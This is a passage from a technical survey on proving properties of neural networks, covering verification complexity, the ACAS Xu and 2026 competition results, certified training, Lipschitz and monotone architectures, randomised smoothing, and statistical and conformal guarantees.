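The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much branching adds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately plain tool, SuperSimple, which tries projected gradient descent, then linear relaxation, and then stops. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which also branches, proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, since the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that simple relaxation could solve.

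### Why no known method is always fast

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a list of the ReLUs that are active at the counterexample, because once these are fixed, a linear program can quickly check whether a counterexample exists. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that there is none.

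The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. The outputs of such neurons, one per clause, therefore sum to 0 exactly when every clause is true.

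The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to one half makes the sum 0 even when the puzzle has no solution. One way to rule out these values is to also compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes this expression 0 for every variable, and also makes the clause sum 0, solves the puzzle. A verifier that can always find such an input, or show that none exists, can therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

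If P ≠ NP, as is generally believed, the theorem implies that every complete verifier has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial on some family of networks. It doesn't imply that the networks people train belong to such a family. It also doesn't apply to interval bounds, which are always fast because they can return "unknown". One competition benchmark consists of 100 encoded 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, half of them solvable, and four tools answered all 100 correctly.

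How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the weights implement the network's function. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have fewer stable neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of whether a proof will succeed.

A proof by branch and bound may consist of millions of cases, and complexity theorists doubt that every true property has a short proof. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

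### ACAS Xu

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its designers trained 45 small networks to reproduce a large table of scores. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

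Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first applies to all inputs in which the intruder is at least about 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. For these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The second property requires that, in the same kind of situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score of the five. The third forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The fifth requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

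Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for this purpose, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only when repeated corrections fail. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

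Checking the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The first property holds for all 45 networks, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each proof, not counting start-up. Most of the counterexamples concern the second property. In those, the network advises a turn although the intruder is distant and slow, which is probably a nuisance rather than a danger. Each of the 50 problems in a newer set, which judging by its name is about whether the networks are monotonic, has a counterexample.

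### What the tools can do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent. SuperSimple solved 46 per cent. Teams tune the leading tools to the benchmarks, so the lower figure is perhaps closer to what someone without expert knowledge can expect. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks.

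| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proven | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
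| Small images, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small images, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table without difficulty, although some of that network's 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. Only two of the 13 tools proved any properties of the smallest network. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which replace ReLU with a sign function that jumps between −1 and 1.

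The 94 per cent applies to a selected set of problems, so it does not estimate the chance of success on a new one. The participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main track, and the time limits are mostly a few minutes or less. Many of the input domains are tiny. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the label has to stay the same when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of those 100 properties. By contrast, a benchmark about safety certificates for controllers covers the whole bounded state space, though the states have only two to six dimensions. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems.

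Results from different years are hard to compare because the benchmarks change. In 2025, α,β-CROWN also won, with 2,575 problems solved on 16 benchmarks.

The best tools rarely give incorrect verdicts, but some others give many. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect verdict for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for a new tool, Agate. These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, which explains Agate's total. Its developer says a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it had found.

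The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT got 963 answers right and 86 wrong, for a total of 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points. The competition counts a negative total as zero.

α,β-CROWN made its only error on SoundnessBench, a benchmark from its own team. Vibecheck came second, with no recorded errors in the main track. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months.

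The number of errors the organisers find depends on how strictly they check counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports 55 incorrect results for SobolBox when a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly, and 437 with a tolerance of one millionth. The second count is higher because the tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted SobolBox's "proven" verdicts. SobolBox samples the input domain and reports a property as proven if the extreme outputs it finds are acceptable. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". α,β-CROWN had no errors in either count.

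An error can also go unnoticed. On the transformer networks in the table, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received the full score because nobody produced a counterexample. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT had 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its 200 claimed proofs need independent confirmation.

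### Training networks to be provable

Developers can also train a network in a way that makes it easier to verify. Certified training penalises wrong scores on each example, as ordinary training does, but also penalises the worst scores that the bounds allow anywhere in a small box around the example. With interval bounds, the training algorithm takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, and adjusts the weights as if the network had produced them. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The trained network still needs verifying, because training lowers these penalties but doesn't guarantee that the property holds.

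Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness. A radius of 2/255 means each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2.

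| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

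CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent of its images right. Certified training for a radius of 2/255 lowers this to about 84 per cent, and a radius of 8/255 lowers it by another 26 percentage points. These figures don't show how much of the loss comes from making the network robust and how much from making that robustness provable. A developer has to choose the radius before training, and the lower accuracy applies even to images that nobody tampers with.

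The timeouts make some comparisons impossible. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but if all unresolved images were robust, its true figure could be as high as 74.61 per cent, compared with 72.62 per cent for the normal network. We therefore can't tell which is more robust. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training.

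### When the domain, the network or the weights change

A proof for one input domain also covers every subset of that domain, but the verifier's verdict alone proves nothing about inputs outside it. For f with inputs between 0 and 2, the Lipschitz constant still gives an upper bound of 1 + 2 = 3. This bound is loose, because the true maximum is 2, which a new run of the verifier would find.

A larger version of a network is a different function and needs its own proof, though any earlier proof still holds for the original. The verifier may run out of time before settling the property for the larger network. In Kaulen's experiment at 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts. A timeout leaves the property undecided and is not evidence for or against it.

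If a tool can only bound the outputs of one of a network's operations, rather than compute them exactly, its proofs remain valid, but it may fail to prove some true properties. If the tool cannot handle the operation at all, people often verify a substitute. Some database systems, for example, use a tree of networks in which the first selects which of the others to run. Verifiers handle this selection poorly, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. The substitute for an object detector based on the YOLO design has a much smaller network in place of the main part. A proof about a substitute does not apply to the original system unless somebody also proves how far their outputs can differ.

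Retraining changes the weights, so a yes-or-no result about the old weights no longer applies, however small the change. A bound on the change can preserve a weaker guarantee. Suppose that each of the four first-layer weights of f changes by at most δ and everything else stays the same. With inputs between 0 and 1, each weighted sum changes by at most 2δ. Since a ReLU never amplifies a change, f changes by at most 4δ and is at most 1 + 4δ. For δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.04. Some verifiers, such as NNV from Vanderbilt University, can calculate such guarantees for larger networks.

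Retraining seldom comes with a useful limit on how far the weights move, though, so in practice the verifier has to be run again after each update. This takes seconds per property for a network the size of those in ACAS Xu. For an image classifier, it can take 1,000 seconds per image and end without an answer.

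## Properties that the architecture guarantees whatever the training

Developers can choose an architecture (the arrangement of the layers and the rules their weights obey) that guarantees a property for every network built on it. They then do not need to verify the network again after each update, because the proof does not depend on the particular weights or the training data and is complete before training begins.

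Penalising a network during training for violating a property does not guarantee that the property will hold. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that developers usually apply such penalties at the training examples, so the property may fail on inputs unlike them.

### Monotone networks

A network is monotone in all its inputs if it has no negative weights and its activation function never falls as its input rises. If one input rises and the others stay fixed, every weighted sum in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so does every neuron's output. The same argument then applies to each later layer, up to the network's output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) contains this proof and a simple way to rule out negative weights, which is to train an unrestricted number w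 and use w² as the weight.

Often the output should rise with only some of the inputs. The developer then requires the first-layer weights to be non-negative for those inputs only, and keeps all later weights non-negative. If the output should fall as an input rises, that input's first-layer weights must be zero or negative. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) credits the oldest version of this construction to Archer and Wang in 1993.

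A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a drug response that rises and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues prove that networks with four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. Each layer reverses the direction of change, so an even number of layers restores the original direction.

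Their own design, a variant of this idea, classified 69.5 per cent of test cases correctly on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and 65.4 per cent on a dataset of loan defaults. It matched or beat the other monotone methods on both. The comparison did not include an unrestricted network, so the results don't show whether monotonicity reduces accuracy.

Monotonicity makes some other properties easy to check. If every input has its own range, the output is highest when all the inputs are at the top of their ranges, so one evaluation gives the exact maximum. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use the same idea to prove that a physical system never enters an unsafe state. They train a monotone network as the certificate and need to check it only at the boundaries of finitely many cells. Their largest example is a network of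 oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The method works only if the system itself is monotone, as some traffic models are, and every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For Euclidean distance, the constant of a layer's weighted sums is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The biases don't affect this constant, because they cancel when one compares two inputs, and the constant of ReLU is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains how to keep every factor in the product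 at 1.

One way to keep the spectral norm at 1 starts from an arbitrary square matrix θ, which training can adjust freely. Subtracting its transpose gives A = θ − θᵀ, and the layer uses the matrix exponential

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

as its weights. Transposing A only changes its sign, so Wᵀ = exp(−A), which is the inverse of W. A matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal, and orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 for every θ.

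A known constant yields a robustness certificate for a classifier. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores, and let M be the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. If the input changes by δ, the scores change by some vector v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The top score's lead over a competitor j changes by v_top − v_j. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the size of this change is at most √2‖v‖₂, and hence at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The lead was at least M, so it stays positive whenever

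‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L).

No input change below this radius can alter the decision. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) contains an early statement of the result. Brau and colleagues generalise it to other norms. If a p-norm measures both inputs and scores, 2^(1/q) replaces √2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the maximum norm, which measures a change by the largest change in any one coordinate, the factor is 2.

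M comes from the scores and L from the architecture, so calculating the radius requires only one run of the network. L holds for every input, so nobody has to declare an input domain. The system can certify each input as it arrives, even one that nobody foresaw, whereas a verifier may need many minutes per image.

The radius still depends on the margin, and hence on the weights. A large margin gives little protection unless L is small. Brau and colleagues show this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to remove it. A network with L = 1 needs a margin of only 0.34 for a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

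### Certified accuracy on images

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. Their training algorithm moves the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. The table gives the results of their largest networks. Radii are Euclidean distances, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1. "Extra images" means they added synthetic pictures to the training data.

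| Images | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, extra images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
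| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained a second ImageNet network for a radius of 1, and it reached only 41.0 per cent standard accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at that radius. Part of the improvement seen with extra images came from using larger networks. With the network size held at 256 million parameters, the extra images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent at the smallest radius and from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent at the largest. Unlike randomised smoothing, which certifies an image only with a stated probability, these certificates involve no chance.

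The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of length 36/255 could alter one of them by 36 levels out of 255, or all of them by about 0.65 levels each. Kaulen's certified accuracies cannot be compared directly with these because he used the maximum norm. His smallest CIFAR-10 radius allows every value to change by 2 levels, which gives a Euclidean length of about 111/255, just beyond the radius in the last column. Developers can also bound the Lipschitz constant directly in the maximum norm. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods are clearly the best for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in that norm.

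The method does not suit every architecture. An attention layer, the core of a transformer, applies weights that depend partly on the input itself. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Substitutes for attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

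The certificate also assumes that the program calculates L and the scores correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports exploitable errors in earlier certification programs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports certificates that are false because of rounding.

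### What a loose constant costs

The network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals |x₁ − x₂|. If each input changes by at most d, x₁ − x₂ changes by at most 2d, and so does f. Going from (1, 0) to (1 + d, −d) raises f by exactly 2d, so the Lipschitz constant of f in the maximum norm is 2.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a larger number, 4. In this norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, which is 2 for both the first layer and the output. Like the interval bound on f, the product is too large because it is calculated as if both neurons could rise at once.

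Suppose the inputs can fall outside the unit square by up to d on each side. Every point of the enlarged square lies within distance d of the original one, where f is at most 1, so the bound becomes 1 + 2d with the true constant, or 1 + 4d with the cruder one. If the thermometers can be off by 0.05, the true constant gives 1.1 again and the cruder one gives 1.2. Both bounds limit how much the guarantee weakens, but an engineer whose valve tolerates at most 1.1 can use only the first.

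A different activation removes the gap, because a single neuron that takes the absolute value of x₁ − x₂ computes the same function, and the product of its constants is 2. Brau and colleagues note that ordinary stacks of ReLU layers with norm 1 cannot represent the absolute value at its full slope. By default, three quarters of the neurons in each LipNeXt layer take absolute values, and the rest leave their inputs unchanged.

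### Output layers that project onto an allowed set

Suppose a network computes how much two power stations should produce, and the total has to equal a demand of 100 megawatts. Its initial values are 30 and 50. A final layer replaces them with the nearest pair that adds up to 100, which is 40 and 60. If the second station can produce at most 55, the nearest allowed pair is 45 and 55.

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, build such a layer for allowed sets that can vary with the input. If x is the input and C(x) the allowed set, the layer returns the point of C(x) nearest to the network's proposal. The proof that the output is always allowed is immediate, because the layer selects only from C(x). It requires the set to be non-empty and closed, so that a nearest point exists. The set should also be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points,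 so that there is only one nearest point. (If there were two, the point halfway between them would be allowed and nearer.)

A guard could apply the same correction after training. But if the layer is present during training, the rest of the network learns to make proposals that work well once corrected.

If demand exceeds what the two stations can produce together, no allowed output exists and the guarantee no longer holds. Requiring convexity also rules out some ordinary constraints. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the path halfway between runs into the obstacle, so the allowed paths do not form a convex set. *ENFORCE* (2025) lists only two methods that attempt to enforce general nonlinear equations and inequalities linking a network's inputs and outputs.

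A layer can also miss the theorem's guarantee if it only approximates the nearest point. Grontas and colleagues approach that point step by step and stop after a fixed number of steps. The equations hold at every step, so the stations would produce exactly 100 megawatts in total, but the second station might slightly exceed its limit of 55. With enough steps, the output comes as close to the nearest point as desired. *CAffNet* (2026) describes a layer that satisfies linear constraints without this approximation, even if some are redundant.

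### Is a constant function good enough?

The properties that an architecture guarantees ensure very little about correctness, because even a constant function can have them. It never falls as an input rises, its Lipschitz constant is 0, and its output lies in a fixed allowed set if the constant is in that set. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but right only 10 per cent of the time. Brau and colleagues likewise point out that their certificates show that a prediction is stable but not that it is right. If the network is wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer nearby. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but measuring it requires labelled examples from some application.

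Properties guaranteed by the architecture limit the errors a network can make. Suppose the architecture ensures that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the right value changes by at most K. If a test finds that the output for one input is within e of the right value, the error at a distance r from that input is at most e + (L + K)r. With e = 0.1, L = K = 1 and r = 0.05, this is 0.2. Without a bound on L, the test implies nothing about even the closest neighbouring input. Likewise, if the architecture ensures that a schedule for power stations meets demand, a poor schedule may waste money but will still meet demand. A loan model that is monotone in income may reject the wrong people, but never because they earn too much.

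This reply is convincing only if the right answers also have the property. For example, the function |x₁ − x₂| is 1 at (0, 1) and 0 at (1, 1). A network whose output never falls as x₁ rises must be off by at least 0.5 at one of these points, so its worst-case error is no smaller than if it always output 0.5.

If the right answers have the guaranteed property, the architecture does not necessarily prevent a network from producing them. Besides the theorem on monotone networks, Brau and colleagues cite one for functions with a single output and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) contains one for continuous functions whose outputs lie in a convex allowed set. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The 57 per cent on ImageNet is far below what unrestricted networks achieve.

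### When the norm does not match real changes

A Lipschitz certificate covers every change smaller than its radius in the chosen norm, and no others. Brightening all the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1 per cent of the scale is hard to see, but the change has a Euclidean length of 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, more than the largest radius in the table (108/255 ≈ 0.42). Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel changes 96 values by 1 each, a change of length about 9.8. The network may well give the same label in both cases, but the certificate does not prove it.

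The opposite mismatch occurs when two inputs are a small distance apart but have different right answers. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that measure distance in edits, such as inserting or deleting a character. Turning "is safe" into "is not safe" takes four insertions, so a classifier that is certifiably stable under four edits has to give both phrases the same label. In a table of personal data, the distance depends on the units, because a change of 1 could mean one euro of income or one year of age. The theorem holds for any choice of units, so somebody who knows the application has to choose them.

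A bound in one norm can sometimes be converted into a bound in another. If camera noise changes each of an image's n colour values by at most t, the Euclidean length of the total change is at most t√n. For a CIFAR-10 image with noise of one level (1/255) per value, that is about 55/255, which is within a certified radius of 72/255 but exceeds one of 36/255. The factor √n grows with resolution and reaches 388 for an image with 150,528 values. The certificate can cover rain on the lens only if someone first bounds how much the drops can change the pixel values.

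## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

When a property fails on a few inputs, or a network is too large to verify, it may still be possible to give a weaker guarantee that allows failures but bounds their probability.

The value of a probabilistic guarantee depends on where the randomness comes from. A developer who adds random noise to an image chooses the noise distribution and so knows it exactly. If the randomness comes from which patients visit a clinic, nobody knows the distribution, and the guarantee relies on an assumption about it that may be false.

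### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. The sharpest form of its guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that the original classifier h is most likely to choose after random noise has changed every colour value:

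g(x) = the label c for which P(h(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The noise ε has an independent normal distribution in each coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose that h gives the top label to the noisy image with probability at least p, and that p is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If the runner-up label has probability at most q, the formula becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which gives a larger radius when several labels share the remaining probability.

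The noisy versions of x form a cloud, and changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. This can lower the probability of the top label. The drop is largest when h assigns that label to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.91. A change of length 1.16 lowers it to one half, where the label can change.

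The proof uses no fact about h except p, so someone who can only query a network, and therefore cannot run a verifier on it, can still certify its smoothed version. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because for any change longer than the radius there is a classifier with the same p whose smoothed label changes.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On an image with 150,528 colour values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194.

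### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program first runs h on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label. It then runs h on 100,000 new noisy copies, counts how often that label appears, and calculates a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.1 per cent. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. The program needs a second batch because it chose the label for appearing often in the first, so the first count would tend to overstate p.

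The certificate for any one image is therefore false with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. A million images could have 1,000 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unsuitable for security-critical applications in which certificates must be absolute. But a developer can make errors much rarer. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion then requires only three times as many copies for the same radius.

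A larger radius requires many more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of the images, compared with 1 per cent when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions with changes slightly shorter than the radius.

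Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Radius | Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. At radius 1, the 37 per cent from 2019 is still well above the 22.4 per cent that Hu and colleagues reached in 2026 with a certificate that holds with certainty. With 500 photographs, sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the difference.

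Recent work has mainly reduced the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. The proof for standard smoothing doesn't use this approximation, so a user of the faster method has to check how its proof accounts for the approximation error.

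The same work shows that certified accuracy depends heavily on training. It lists results for earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5 in the norm that adds up the changes to all colour values. Certified accuracy was between 55.7 and 69.8 per cent when h was trained on noisy images, and between 10.2 and 12.8 per cent when it wasn't, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The theorem holds for any classifier, but it can certify little for one that often misclassifies noisy images.

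The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so it does not protect a company that deploys h instead. The noise must also be independent of the image, because an attacker who can predict the program's random numbers could search for an image on which those particular samples give a wrong result. Even when both conditions are met, an attacker can make changes larger than the radius, and *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

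### What a clean test run proves

When a system's environment is random, the simplest guarantee comes from testing. Suppose testers draw 3,000 inputs independently from the distribution that the system will meet in operation, and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent for p = 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with the same confidence. The same calculation applies when a classifier gives the same label to every sampled noisy copy of an input.

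A 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. A system whose failure rate is above the stated bound would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, which is different from a 95 per cent chance that this particular system is safe.

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. Very low bounds require many more tests. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion.

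Independence matters as much as the number of tests. If the 3,000 inputs are video frames from 30 drives, and the 100 frames from each drive are nearly identical, the testers effectively have 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A developer might test 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and each on fresh inputs. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The developer can correct for this by requiring a higher confidence level for each test, which raises the bound for 3,000 inputs to 0.2 per cent.

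Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure rate = Σ O(x) · [1 if the network is wrong at x, otherwise 0].

O is the operational profile, the probability of meeting each input in operation. The paper identifies this sum with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. The sum depends on O, so two companies that use the same network can have different failure rates. A test result for one company applies to the other only if their profiles are similar.

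Bensalem and colleagues think a perfect model is unlikely to exist for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find, and they recommend aiming for statistical guarantees. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, testing and simulation give no formal guarantees, while statistical verification gives probabilistic ones. The difference is how testers choose their inputs. An engineer who picks 3,000 difficult cases may well find more bugs than random sampling would, but if the engineer finds none, the 3/n rule does not apply.

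### Conformal prediction

A test run bounds how often a model is wrong, while conformal prediction widens each prediction until it is right often enough. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common version, split conformal prediction, which needs a trained model and calibration cases, which are past cases not used in training.

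Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a tank an hour ahead, and an engineer wants intervals that contain the true temperature 90 per cent of the time. The engineer has 99 calibration cases, calculates the distance between the predicted and actual temperature in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. With n cases and a permitted failure rate α, the engineer selects the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, which here is the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.8 degrees and the model now predicts 61 degrees, the interval runs from 59.2 to 62.8 degrees.

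The proof extends the earlier argument that a new error has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all 99 past ones. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90 per cent, in which case it is no larger than 1.8 degrees and the interval contains the true temperature.

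Because the argument uses only ranks, it works for any model and any distribution of errors, and a bad model only makes the intervals wider. For a classifier, the prediction is the set of all labels whose error is at most the threshold. The error of a label can be, for example, 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to it.

The proof does assume exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases does not depend on their order. This is a weaker assumption than independence. If an auditor checks 99 randomly chosen files from a pile of 100, the files are not independent, because removing each one changes what is left. But every order is equally likely, so the guarantee holds for the last file. Successive temperatures in a tank usually violate the assumption, because the tank behaves differently in January than in July.

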